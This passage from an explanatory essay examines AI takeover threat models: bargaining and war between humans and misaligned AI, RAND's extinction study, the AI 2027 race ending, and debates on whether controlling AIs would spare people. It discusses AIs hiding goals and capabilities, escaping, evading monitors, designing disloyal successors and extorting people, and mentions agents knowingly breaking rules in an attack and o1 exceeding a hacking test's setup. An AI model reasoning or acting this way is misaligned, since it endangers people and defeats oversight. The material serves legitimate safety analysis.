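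In the simplest version, which adds M and F to the earlier condition for a takeover, the AI makes the attempt if:

p × (W − M) + (1 − p) × F > S

If W is 100, M is 10, F is 0 and the peaceful alternative is worth 70, the AI needs a 78 percent chance of success. If failure is worse than nothing and F is −100, it needs an 89 percent chance.

In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name. She might decide against it because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong or fears prison. None of these reasons has to be enough on its own. Similarly, people could give AI systems several moderate reasons to behave, even if they cannot give the systems perfect values.

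Carlsmith points out that the usual argument that an AI would take over needs little of this calculation, because it assumes that the AI could do so very easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure then hardly matters, the AI can avoid any method it objects to, and even a slight preference for ruling the world is enough to motivate it. In an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI that wants to make a single paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Takeover would be much less attractive to this AI if the attempt carried even a 1 percent risk that somebody would destroy the paperclip.

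One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* replied that a misaligned AI would place almost no value on the best outcome it could get peacefully, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. If so, it would fight even with poor odds of winning. But an AI could value what we let it have without sharing our values. For example, an AI that wants paperclips would value a salary it could spend on paperclips.

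### Barnett's case for letting AI systems get rich

*Consider granting AIs freedom* contains the core of Barnett's settlement argument. He expects the first capable, misaligned agents to be too weak to take over the world. Because people will be able to alter them or switch them off at any time, they will have good reason to hide their goals and try to escape. He suggests giving them some of the freedoms adults have, such as owning property and making contracts. An AI that wanted paperclips could then take a job and buy them openly. Stealing would be a worse plan for an AI of roughly human ability, because people might catch and deactivate it, and then it could not buy any more.

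Barnett wants these freedoms alongside controls on AI. He thinks they would have little downside if AI systems shared our goals, since such systems could give their income to people. He also excludes AIs that want to steal or break rules for the sake of it, but expects them to be a small minority.

In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he adds that a violent takeover would threaten many AI systems as well as people. Any AI whose plans it disrupted would have a reason to fight back, and each new ally the plotters recruited could expose them. He therefore expects a future war for control of the world would have people and AIs on both sides. He also notes that the rest of the world has not taken what he owns by force, even though hardly anyone shares his values.

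Barnett argues that an AI that could easily take over might still not benefit from doing so, because the gain over compromise may shrink as takeover gets easier. This is correct in the bargaining model. An AI that has a 99 percent chance of winning and would lose almost nothing by fighting can get 98.9 percent or more of what is at stake by negotiating. It then has little left to fight for, but that is because people have conceded nearly everything.

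The longest reply to *Consider granting AIs freedom* compares the proposal to ending burglary by giving burglars the money. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that would gain by breaking it has a reason to look for a way to do so. An AI that owns property can make more paperclips than one that doesn't, and one that can also secretly release a pandemic might make still more. Suppose releasing the pandemic would double the AI's wealth if it went undetected, but there was a 40 percent chance that the AI would be caught and lose everything. On average, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth, so it would expect to gain from the crime.

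Barnett answers that societies change their rules when cheating becomes advantageous. Schools whose students cheat with ChatGPT, for example, can make them work under supervision. He thinks people learned to respect property and contracts mostly because doing so worked, and that AI systems could learn the same. The critic thinks this overlooks how much people care about the good opinion of others. Laws work fairly well when 99 percent of police officers and judges want to follow them, but they would work much less well if nearly everyone, including the enforcers, obeyed only when it benefited them.

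Another reader pointed out that institutions restrain companies and states reasonably well, even though both can also be ruthless. But people run companies and states, a difference from AI systems that also applies to Grace's comparison to corporations. The critic added that companies lobby to weaken the rules that bind them, and AI systems could do the same. Copies of one AI could have identical goals, which would make it easier for them to band together against everyone else.

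The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. They knew they were breaking rules and mostly went ahead, as the critic would expect. But many of them had tasks they could not complete honestly, so they did not have the lawful alternative Barnett recommends.

### How rights could change the game

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, work out a legal version of this proposal using game theory. They first describe what happens without rights. People can attack a misaligned AI, which includes switching it off or retraining it, or they can leave it alone. The AI has the same choice about people. The payoffs are illustrative:

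| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each they could have had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein assume that each side would try to disable the other permanently, since a defeated opponent could otherwise recover and strike back.

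Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would help only in some cases. Suppose people force the AI to work for them but leave it 1,500 of the 5,000. The AI would then rather obey than get 1,000 from a mutual attack, and people would keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if an unopposed attack yielded only 3,999, people could not give the AI even 1,000 and still keep 3,000. The AI would also doubt that people would keep their promise, because they lose exactly what it gains from every concession.

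Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. A contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other would be of little use, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it, but they could make ordinary trades. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the agreement. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades it has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

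This answer to the prisoner's dilemma is ingenious, but it depends on trust and patience. Mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000) than by trading (0). If a lifetime of trade were worth 6,000, each side would have to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would trade for trading to be the better choice. If it were worth 10,000, 17 percent would be enough. The figure of 1,667 trades also holds only if a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. If each side valued every trade 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total would never pass 5,000.

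The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 no matter how long the two sides have traded. In a growing economy, there would be more to seize every year. Trade could also make the AI stronger, since the AI could spend its earnings on more computers, lobbying or weapons.

The largest difficulty is that a stronger party can replace its trading partner. AI systems have to trade with people now because people own nearly all the computers. Under full automation, AI systems could make for themselves almost everything that people might sell. If the gain from each trade fell from 3 to 0.01, it would take half a million rounds of trade to yield more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep people useful for longer than many expect, but as machines get cheaper, people can also charge less. Salib and Goldstein accept that some systems might be powerful enough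 not to need or fear people. They would prefer governments to delay powerful agents until developers can make them safe. They propose AI rights as a second-best solution because they doubt that governments will manage this delay worldwide.

### Disagreement about who would win

Simon Goldstein is less hopeful in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (AI and Society, 2025). He gives several reasons why people and AI systems might fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

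The AI and people might disagree about p, the AI's chance of winning. Suppose the AI puts it at 80 percent and people put it at 30 percent. With the costs used earlier, the AI demands at least 70 percent of the resources and people offer at most 45 percent, so no deal satisfies both. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the AI's estimate of p exceeds people's estimate by more than c_A + c_H, which is 25 percentage points in this example.

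Such a gap is quite plausible. Rival states can count each other's tanks and study earlier wars, but nobody has fought a war against AI. Goldstein points out that nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. Researchers understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions, and systems that behave predictably in tests may behave unexpectedly elsewhere. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, at speeds people cannot follow.

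Uncertainty about who would win would not cause a war if both sides were equally unsure, but Goldstein expects their estimates to differ, partly because AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people. People may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool that will always obey puts humanity's chance of victory at 100 percent and sees no reason to negotiate. Both sides would also have a motive to bluff. An AI could try to resolve the disagreement by showing what it can do, but if it revealed a way into military computers, people would close it.

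### Why a deal might not last

A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds of winning a war today, because the balance of power may change. Suppose people and an AI with an 80 percent chance of victory agree that people will keep 20 percent of what is at stake. The AI then improves until it has a 99 percent chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of only 0.1 percent of the total by fighting. Attacking would now gain it 98.9 percent on average, while the deal gives it only 80. Because no court could hold it to its promise, it could break the agreement or demand a new one that left people with 1.1 percent or less.

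If people see this coming, they have a reason to fight while they still have a chance. Suppose the world produces 1 unit a year, the AI will reach its full strength next year, and a war now would settle who gets everything from then on. Fighting now would get people an average of 0.2 units a year, minus a one-off loss of 0.15. Waiting would get them at most 0.011 units a year from next year. Over seven years or more, people would get more on average by fighting now, even if the AI offered them this year's entire output to keep the peace.

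Most people would probably not take that gamble, since they would have an 80 percent chance of losing and perhaps being killed. They might accept a small and shrinking share instead. People would be much more tempted to attack earlier, when they would still be likely to win and an "attack" might only mean switching off some computers. An AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its abilities until it was strong enough, or to strike first.

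Goldstein cites Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 as an example of a state acting before a rival became stronger. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growth. Fearon argued in later work that states can often avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually, so sudden shifts are more dangerous. AI systems may gain new abilities suddenly, and they increasingly help build their successors.

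Some of the things people and AIs would bargain over would change the balance of power between them. An AI becomes stronger if people let it improve itself, and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. This makes a compromise on either point hard to keep stable, just as two armies would struggle to share a hill that gives whoever holds it a military advantage.

Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI from improving AI. Development has gone the other way. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI's help with research. People could also try to keep c_A high, for example by making sure they could still destroy data centres after a defeat. That would preserve a larger share for them, but the AI would have a strong reason to disable this ability.

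### Whether a war would stay limited

States often fight for limited aims rather than to exterminate the enemy, and they observe limits such as a river, a border or a ban on nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. They work because each side expects the other to recognise them.

Goldstein uses a small game to show how fragile this restraint is. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

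States have that confidence partly because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. AI systems might have neither, and a biological weapon that killed millions of people would not affect a computer. People might also have trouble attacking data centres without killing their own civilians, because the data centres may be in or near cities. These differences matter for the number of deaths, because a limited war over some computers would be much less deadly than one in which each side tried to eliminate the other.

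To create some symmetry, Goldstein suggests separating civilian from military AI, or giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. He also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list", which would match each human city with a computer cluster that people would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. He further suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, because democracies have rarely fought each other. These proposals might make a war less destructive, but several would also give AI systems more power.

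### AI far stronger than people

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models of conflict stop being useful when one side is vastly stronger, because that side loses almost nothing by fighting and so has little reason to negotiate. Salib and Goldstein limit their analysis to a similar middle range, and Barnett's paperclip example also assumes roughly human ability. These works therefore give much better reasons to expect trade with the first capable agents than with a superintelligence.

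How much a war would destroy matters as much as the AI's chance of winning. Goldstein uses a version of the model in which war destroys a fixed fraction of all resources. If it destroyed 20 percent, people could keep up to about 21 percent of resources in a settlement, even if the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning. But the loss could be tiny for an AI that plans far ahead. A war that used up a tenth of one year's output would take only 0.1 percent of its output over a century, even without growth. The AI would bear that loss once, whereas under a settlement it would have to provide for people every year.

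### Whether people's share would keep them alive

The share of output that an AI would find worth conceding to people may be too small to keep eight billion of them alive. At today's world output, 1.1 percent comes to about 77 cents per person per day, little more than half the price of enough staple food. Output would have to grow almost sixfold for that share to pay for a healthy diet for everyone, or about 60-fold if the AI conceded only 0.1 percent.

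Growth could solve this problem, but people would need food before it did. An AI trying to expand quickly would also value resources most at the start, when it could use them to build more machines. People would also need land. Even if everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, they would occupy more than 4 percent of the world's land, not counting the land needed to grow food.

The model also treats humanity as one party, which is unrealistic. An AI would have the most reason to satisfy the people who could hurt it, such as those in governments with nuclear weapons. It could make a generous deal with a few million of them and offer nothing to everyone else.

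The critic of *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that many such settlements would be extortion. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth, and return five minutes later with a larger demand. As the AIs came to have less to lose from war, their offers would get worse. In the end they might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting. Even this offer fits the model, because both sides could prefer it to a war that people were certain to lose.

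Barnett replies that extortion is possible but would not leave people worse off than if nobody had built AI. AI systems would create so much new wealth that people could still have a comfortable retirement, which he would consider worthwhile. He acknowledges that he has not fully defended this view.

He also doubts that powerful AIs would have much reason to kill us. As people lost influence, they would become easier to kill but also get in the way less. He points out that hunter-gatherers almost never interfere with anybody's plans today. But a weak group can still occupy something valuable, as Native Californians did when settlers wanted their land.

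Barnett accepts that people often kill wild animals while clearing forests, but gives three reasons why AIs might treat us better:

- **People can negotiate.** We can talk, plan and keep agreements, which makes it easier to include us in a legal system even if our work has little value.
- **AIs will become obsolete too.** Today's systems may want a rule that protects weaker agents, because they will one day be weaker than their successors.
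- **People could improve themselves.** We might use technology to increase our abilities, or even move our minds onto computers, and so keep up.

The argument from obsolescence is probably the most interesting, because it applies even to selfish AIs. An AI that expects newer AIs to surpass it has a reason to support rules that protect the weak, much as workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. But AIs could adopt a rule that protected older AIs and excluded people. An AI might also have little to fear from its successors if it could give them its own goals.

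The bargaining model alone does not support the promise of a comfortable retirement, because it compares a deal with a war, not with life before AI. New wealth would help people only if they could make the AIs share it. An AI that could win a war with little loss would have no strategic reason to share it, though it might still spare people because it cared about them.

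## Whether AI systems could kill everyone

An AI system with a reason to attack people might still be unable to kill all of them. In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. They counted only complete extinction as success.

### The RAND study

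The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. To test this, they worked out how an AI might exploit three dangers that many people regard as threats to human existence: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, summarises the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

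The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries own, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold, dark years afterward. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland.

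The RAND team took pandemics more seriously. Vermeer calls an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but the attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team wrote in the full report that it could not determine whether such a pandemic was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

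Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But the team concluded that someone who deliberately manufactured far more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that could falsify the hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would add to such a plan.

The study lists four things that an AI would need in any of these cases:

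1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of the four conditions were missing. The first seems too strict, because machine industry could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. The other three are reasonable requirements for a deliberate attack. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he doesn't want to halt AI development, because people value its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for new diseases and more research on AI safety.

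Tests of how much AI helps with biology and hacking have given different results. In a randomised trial in mid-2025, 5.2 percent of novices with access to AI models completed a set of biology laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

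### Why killing most people is easier than killing everyone

Researchers use the term "global catastrophe" for disasters far smaller than extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at 10 percent of the world's population, or about 820 million people. Extinction would require about 8.2 billion deaths, 820 times the lower threshold.

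A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 people alive, an attacker would have to kill about 99.99995 percent of humanity.

The survivors would also be the people who were hardest to reach. When influenza spread around the world in 1918, the governor of American Samoa kept ships' passengers from landing, and nobody there died of it. In neighbouring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship dock, about a fifth of the population died. People in remote places would have the same advantage in a deadlier pandemic, and many would isolate themselves as soon as they heard about it.

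Any survivors might be too few or too scattered to have enough children for the population to recover, although Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concluding this would lead to extinction requires further assumptions about biology and technology. The RAND report adds that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. It also accepts that an attacker could combine methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone.

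### A persistent attacker

Unlike an earthquake or a natural disease, an AI could keep looking for survivors, which considerably raises the odds that it would kill everyone.

Suppose 1,000 isolated groups survive the first attack. If the AI searched only once and had a 99 percent chance of finding each group, it would have about 1 chance in 23,000 of finding them all. If it had only a 50 percent chance of finding any remaining group in a given year but kept searching for 20 years, it would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding them all. This assumes that the groups never get better at hiding, split up or fight back.

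Eradicating a disease is the closest thing people have done to eliminating every human. Health workers wiped out smallpox in 1977 after a ten-year campaign, tracking down the last outbreaks one by one. A similar campaign against polio has reduced cases by more than 99 percent since 1988 but has not finished, partly because wars keep health workers out of some areas. Persistence can therefore work, but eliminating the last cases takes great effort and access to every region.

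The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce such risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND should have started with how an AI could take control, because an AI would do that first and could then kill people by any method, over any length of time. Taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction. For example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death per 8,000 inhabitants of the country.

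The occupation that followed supports the Observatory's argument. The occupiers deported and murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with help from Dutch officials and police. They could not have done this without control of the country. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their territory, and an AI would need comparable force, or people willing to provide it. Many Jews in hiding survived because the Allies eventually defeated Germany, whereas an AI that controlled the whole world would have no outside enemy to stop it.

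The RAND researchers did consider persistence, since their fourth condition exists partly because an attacker would have to pursue the survivors. They disagree with the Observatory mainly about whether to count the power an AI might already have when it started killing. The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence could use methods other than the three RAND studied. A reader replied that even such an AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have named at least one other strategy.

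### What AI systems need to keep running

AI systems run on computers that people power, cool and repair. If an AI killed most people today, fuel deliveries would stop, electricity grids would fail, and nobody would replace broken equipment. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, says the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason not to attack yet.

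Computer chips wear out even if the power stays on. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about half of them. If every such fault were permanent, about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year, and half would have failed after a little over seven years.

An AI could use those seven years to try to replace human industry before its chips ran out, if it had enough robots to start rebuilding. In the meantime, it might need only a few data centres with their own solar panels, batteries and spare parts, rather than the whole world economy. The attempt would be very risky for the AI, and it could avoid that risk by waiting.

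The dependence also protects only the people an AI needs. An AI that controlled the food supply could keep power engineers, miners and chip makers alive and let everyone else die. That would not be extinction, but those workers would be safe only until robots could do their jobs.

### What robots would have to do first

To survive without people, AI systems would need robots that could do every job in a complete industrial chain, including mining and refining materials, running power stations, repairing cables, making chips and building more robots. Advanced chips would probably be the hardest thing to make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts, many of which come from specialised suppliers in other countries.

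Robots were a long way from this in late 2026. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024 and 542,000 new installations that year. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a few movements in one place. Makers of humanoid robots, which might eventually do more varied work, probably shipped fewer than 20,000 in 2025.

An AI could take over robots that people had already built. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If companies had already replaced their workers with robots, an AI that took control of those robots would gain the factories too. Full automation would therefore weaken this protection even if nobody intended it to.

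### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is the best-known complete story of how AI might kill everyone. It has two endings, and people die in the one where the United States and China race to build better AI. They present the scenario as one possible future. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

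Each step in the race ending depends on several assumptions:

| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| October 2027: company and government officials vote 6–4 to keep using an AI that some of the company's researchers think is working against them. | The evidence stays ambiguous, and fear of a Chinese rival two months behind outweighs it. |
| November 2027: the AI designs a successor that serves the AI instead of the company. | It can control its successor's goals, which people failed to do with it, and the weaker AI systems that monitor it do not expose it. |
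| 2028: the successor becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals. | It is very good at ordinary politics, and nobody catches it cheating. |
| 2028: AI-run industrial zones in both countries reach an output of a million robots a month. | Robots can do nearly all factory and building work, and supplies of power and materials keep up. |
| 2029: the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, which both governments believe will serve people. | The two AIs can reach a deal with each other, and inspectors cannot tell what the new system wants. |
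| 2030: the joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. | Defences fail everywhere, nobody stays hidden, and the AI prefers killing people to leaving them alone. |

The AI in this story treats its dependence on people much as the RAND study would suggest. It could attempt an open coup at the end of 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it waits. It kills everyone about two and a half years later, when robots can run the economy. Until then, as the abundance argument predicts, AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and pays for a luxurious basic income.

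The scenario's million robots a month is about 22 times the rate at which companies installed industrial robots in 2024, and these robots would have to be far more capable. If production then doubled every year, factories would make about 50 million robots in two years, or about one for every 70 workers worldwide. That might be enough, since much of the work people do now is for other people. In the scenario, production goes from very few such robots to a million a month within about a year, a much faster start than Binder expects for machine industry.

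But building the robots slowly would only delay this ending. If it took 20 years, the AI could wait, as long as nobody discovered its goals or replaced it. A longer wait would give people more chances to find it out. The first two steps matter more. If the officials had voted the other way, or the monitors had caught the AI designing a disloyal successor, the rest of the story would not have followed.

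### Whether governments would respond in time

Sceptics often answer such stories by arguing that no government would knowingly let an AI become stronger than its own military, and that an AI running in a data centre has no tanks, soldiers or ports. A common reply is that we can be sure a chess grandmaster would beat us even though we can't predict the moves. But a grandmaster can lose if he starts with too few pieces, and AI systems start with almost no physical forces of their own.

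In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the AI 2027 scenario gives advanced AI to only one side. He argues that people would have it too, and could use it to strengthen their defences against disease, hacking and manipulation. He describes death by biological weapons as "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario makes it seem. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo answers that in the race ending people never learn how to make AI systems loyal to them. Buterin's defence therefore works only if at least some advanced AI systems serve people. Today's variety of models and companies makes this plausible, but the companies all use similar training methods, so their models could share similar faults.

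RAND has tested how American officials might react to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the president's top security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer networks around the world.

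The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of these responses were incompatible. Many thought that the country's present capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, backup systems for vital infrastructure and a prepared plan. This is evidence of how prepared people feel, but the exercise did not test real defences, and its scenario assumed that the AI had already spread widely. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports proposals from a later exercise in the series, on AI and biology, for better disease monitoring, early warning and intelligence.

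Switching off an AI that had copied itself widely would be difficult. Vox points out that today's models already run in several data centres at once, so stopping a rogue AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines that option and two others: damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, and sending specialised AI to fight the rogue one. Shutting down the internet or using a pulse would also harm hospitals, power grids and food supplies. Governments could first cut power to the big data centres that house the specialised chips the largest models need, which would hurt far fewer people.

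The sceptics' case is strong for an attack that came soon, while people still controlled the weapons and power stations, but much weaker for the scenario in *AI 2027*, where generals have already handed control of weapons to the AI because they fear falling behind China. Governments would also have to notice the danger before they could respond. OpenAI took two months or more to discover some of its own agents' misbehaviour in June 2026, even though those agents were not planning years ahead.

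## Whether AI systems in control would keep people alive

If AI systems took over and robots did all the work the systems needed, people would have nothing to offer them and little ability to harm them, so bargaining would not protect anyone. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep earlier promises either. People would then stay alive only if the AI systems cared about them or had some other reason to spare them.

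### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that didn't care about people at all would kill them for their energy and materials. It could burn plants and animals for energy, and turn the atoms in our bodies into machines more useful to it than we are. If it also took the sun's light, the Earth would freeze.

Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people themselves could not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the first AI than watching them all forever.

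People often reply that we haven't killed all the horses, even though cars replaced them. Soares answers that the remaining horses are alive because some people like horses. An AI would spare us for the same reason only if it liked having us around more than anything else it could make from the same materials. He thinks getting an AI to care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it good values in general.

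Living things contain very little energy compared with what an AI could collect from the sun. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square metre of plants and animals yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all life on Earth would give an AI about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Machines surrounding the sun would collect that much in less than a thousandth of a second. Soares replies that an AI with no reason to hold back would take the energy from both. That seems right for a completely indifferent AI, but even a very weak reason to hold back could outweigh such a small gain.

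### The sunlight argument

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against some people's hope that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so much bigger. He imagines an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap and give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can easily spare it.

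People couldn't rely on buying the sunlight either, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee they could earn enough to pay for it. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77 when he can get one for less elsewhere.

The sunlight argument assumes that at least one AI would want all the sun's energy. Yudkowsky expects this because companies make more money from systems that persist with hard problems. For example, when OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could break into a computer, the target failed to start. The model found a way to start it and made it output the answer. A company whose AI was content with a single solar panel would regard this as a failure and build a more ambitious one.

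Critics pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, which doesn't help a stranger who wants $77. But Arnault also has a reason to refuse that an AI might not have, since giving $77 to everyone in the world would cost him more than $600 billion, while an AI would have only one Earth to spare. One reader suggested that an AI might also face many claims, if every earlier model asked for its own planet.

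Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the claim that the size of the solar system would protect us. He accepts that an AI could easily keep people alive if it wanted to, since their bodies need only about two quadrillionths of the sun's output.

### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI with human feedback, replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but puts the chance at around 50 percent rather than 99. He estimates that by killing everyone, an AI would eventually control only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources.

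The main disadvantage to an AI of sparing people would be delay. As an earlier section explained, very fast industrial growth could overheat the planet, so an AI that wanted people to survive would have to slow down or protect them first. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year, so a delay would leave the AI with fewer resources. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay would lose about three galaxies, or one five-billionth of everything within reach. A month's delay would then lose about one part in 60 billion.

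Christiano compares this with how people spend money. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. Humanity would willingly spend far more than that on many things most people hardly care about, such as the treatment of fictional characters or respect for gods they don't believe in. Even one concern of this kind that favoured human survival could be enough for an AI to spare us. Christiano can see an argument for putting the chance of such slight concern as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

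He also thinks the danger of a second superintelligence is easy to manage. An advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, adds that even several superintelligent police officers for every living person would take very few of the civilisation's resources.

### Why people might die anyway

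Christiano still thinks people could go extinct after an AI takeover, most likely because of a conflict between powerful AI systems. The AIs would gain almost nothing in the long run if they all expanded a few days sooner, but one that got a few days ahead of its rivals might end up with a much larger share. An AI in such a race might let people die even if it would rather keep them alive.

A weaker AI might have to kill people to win. It could threaten them to make them back down, and then carry out the threat. Killing people might also be its only way to make sure they were harmless. A superintelligence already in full control would have neither problem.

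An AI could also have goals incompatible with our survival. It might want to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, dislike people, or be so impatient that it saw even a short delay as a serious loss. Christiano thinks each of these three dangers (conflict, weakness and unfriendly goals) is more likely than an AI that kills us simply because it doesn't care about us.

Soares doubts that AI systems would fight each other for long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he thinks it would then build improved imitations of people, which he counts as killing us. He doesn't rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, and says he hasn't thought much about such cases because losing the rest of the universe matters far more to him.

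Shulman objected to this order of priorities because most people care much more about whether someone kills them and their families than about who controls distant galaxies. If the chance of death after a takeover were nearer 50 percent, telling the public that death was almost certain would mislead them about what they care about most. Soares answered that his post dealt only with a completely indifferent AI. Christiano and Soares therefore largely agree about what such an AI would do, but disagree about how likely an AI in control is to be that indifferent.

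### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt made numerical estimates based on these considerations in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. All his estimates assume that a takeover has happened, and he counts a takeover as causing extinction only if every human dies because of it within 300 years.

He starts with deaths from industrial expansion. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, either because they care about us or because someone else would reward them for it. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The AIs might be too impatient, they might be locked in an industrial race, or they might never get round to such a minor task. This leaves a chance of about 70 percent that slight concern exists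 and saves people:

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

Greenblatt raises this a little for two reasons. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs care a good deal more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on us, and some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. He ends up with these figures:

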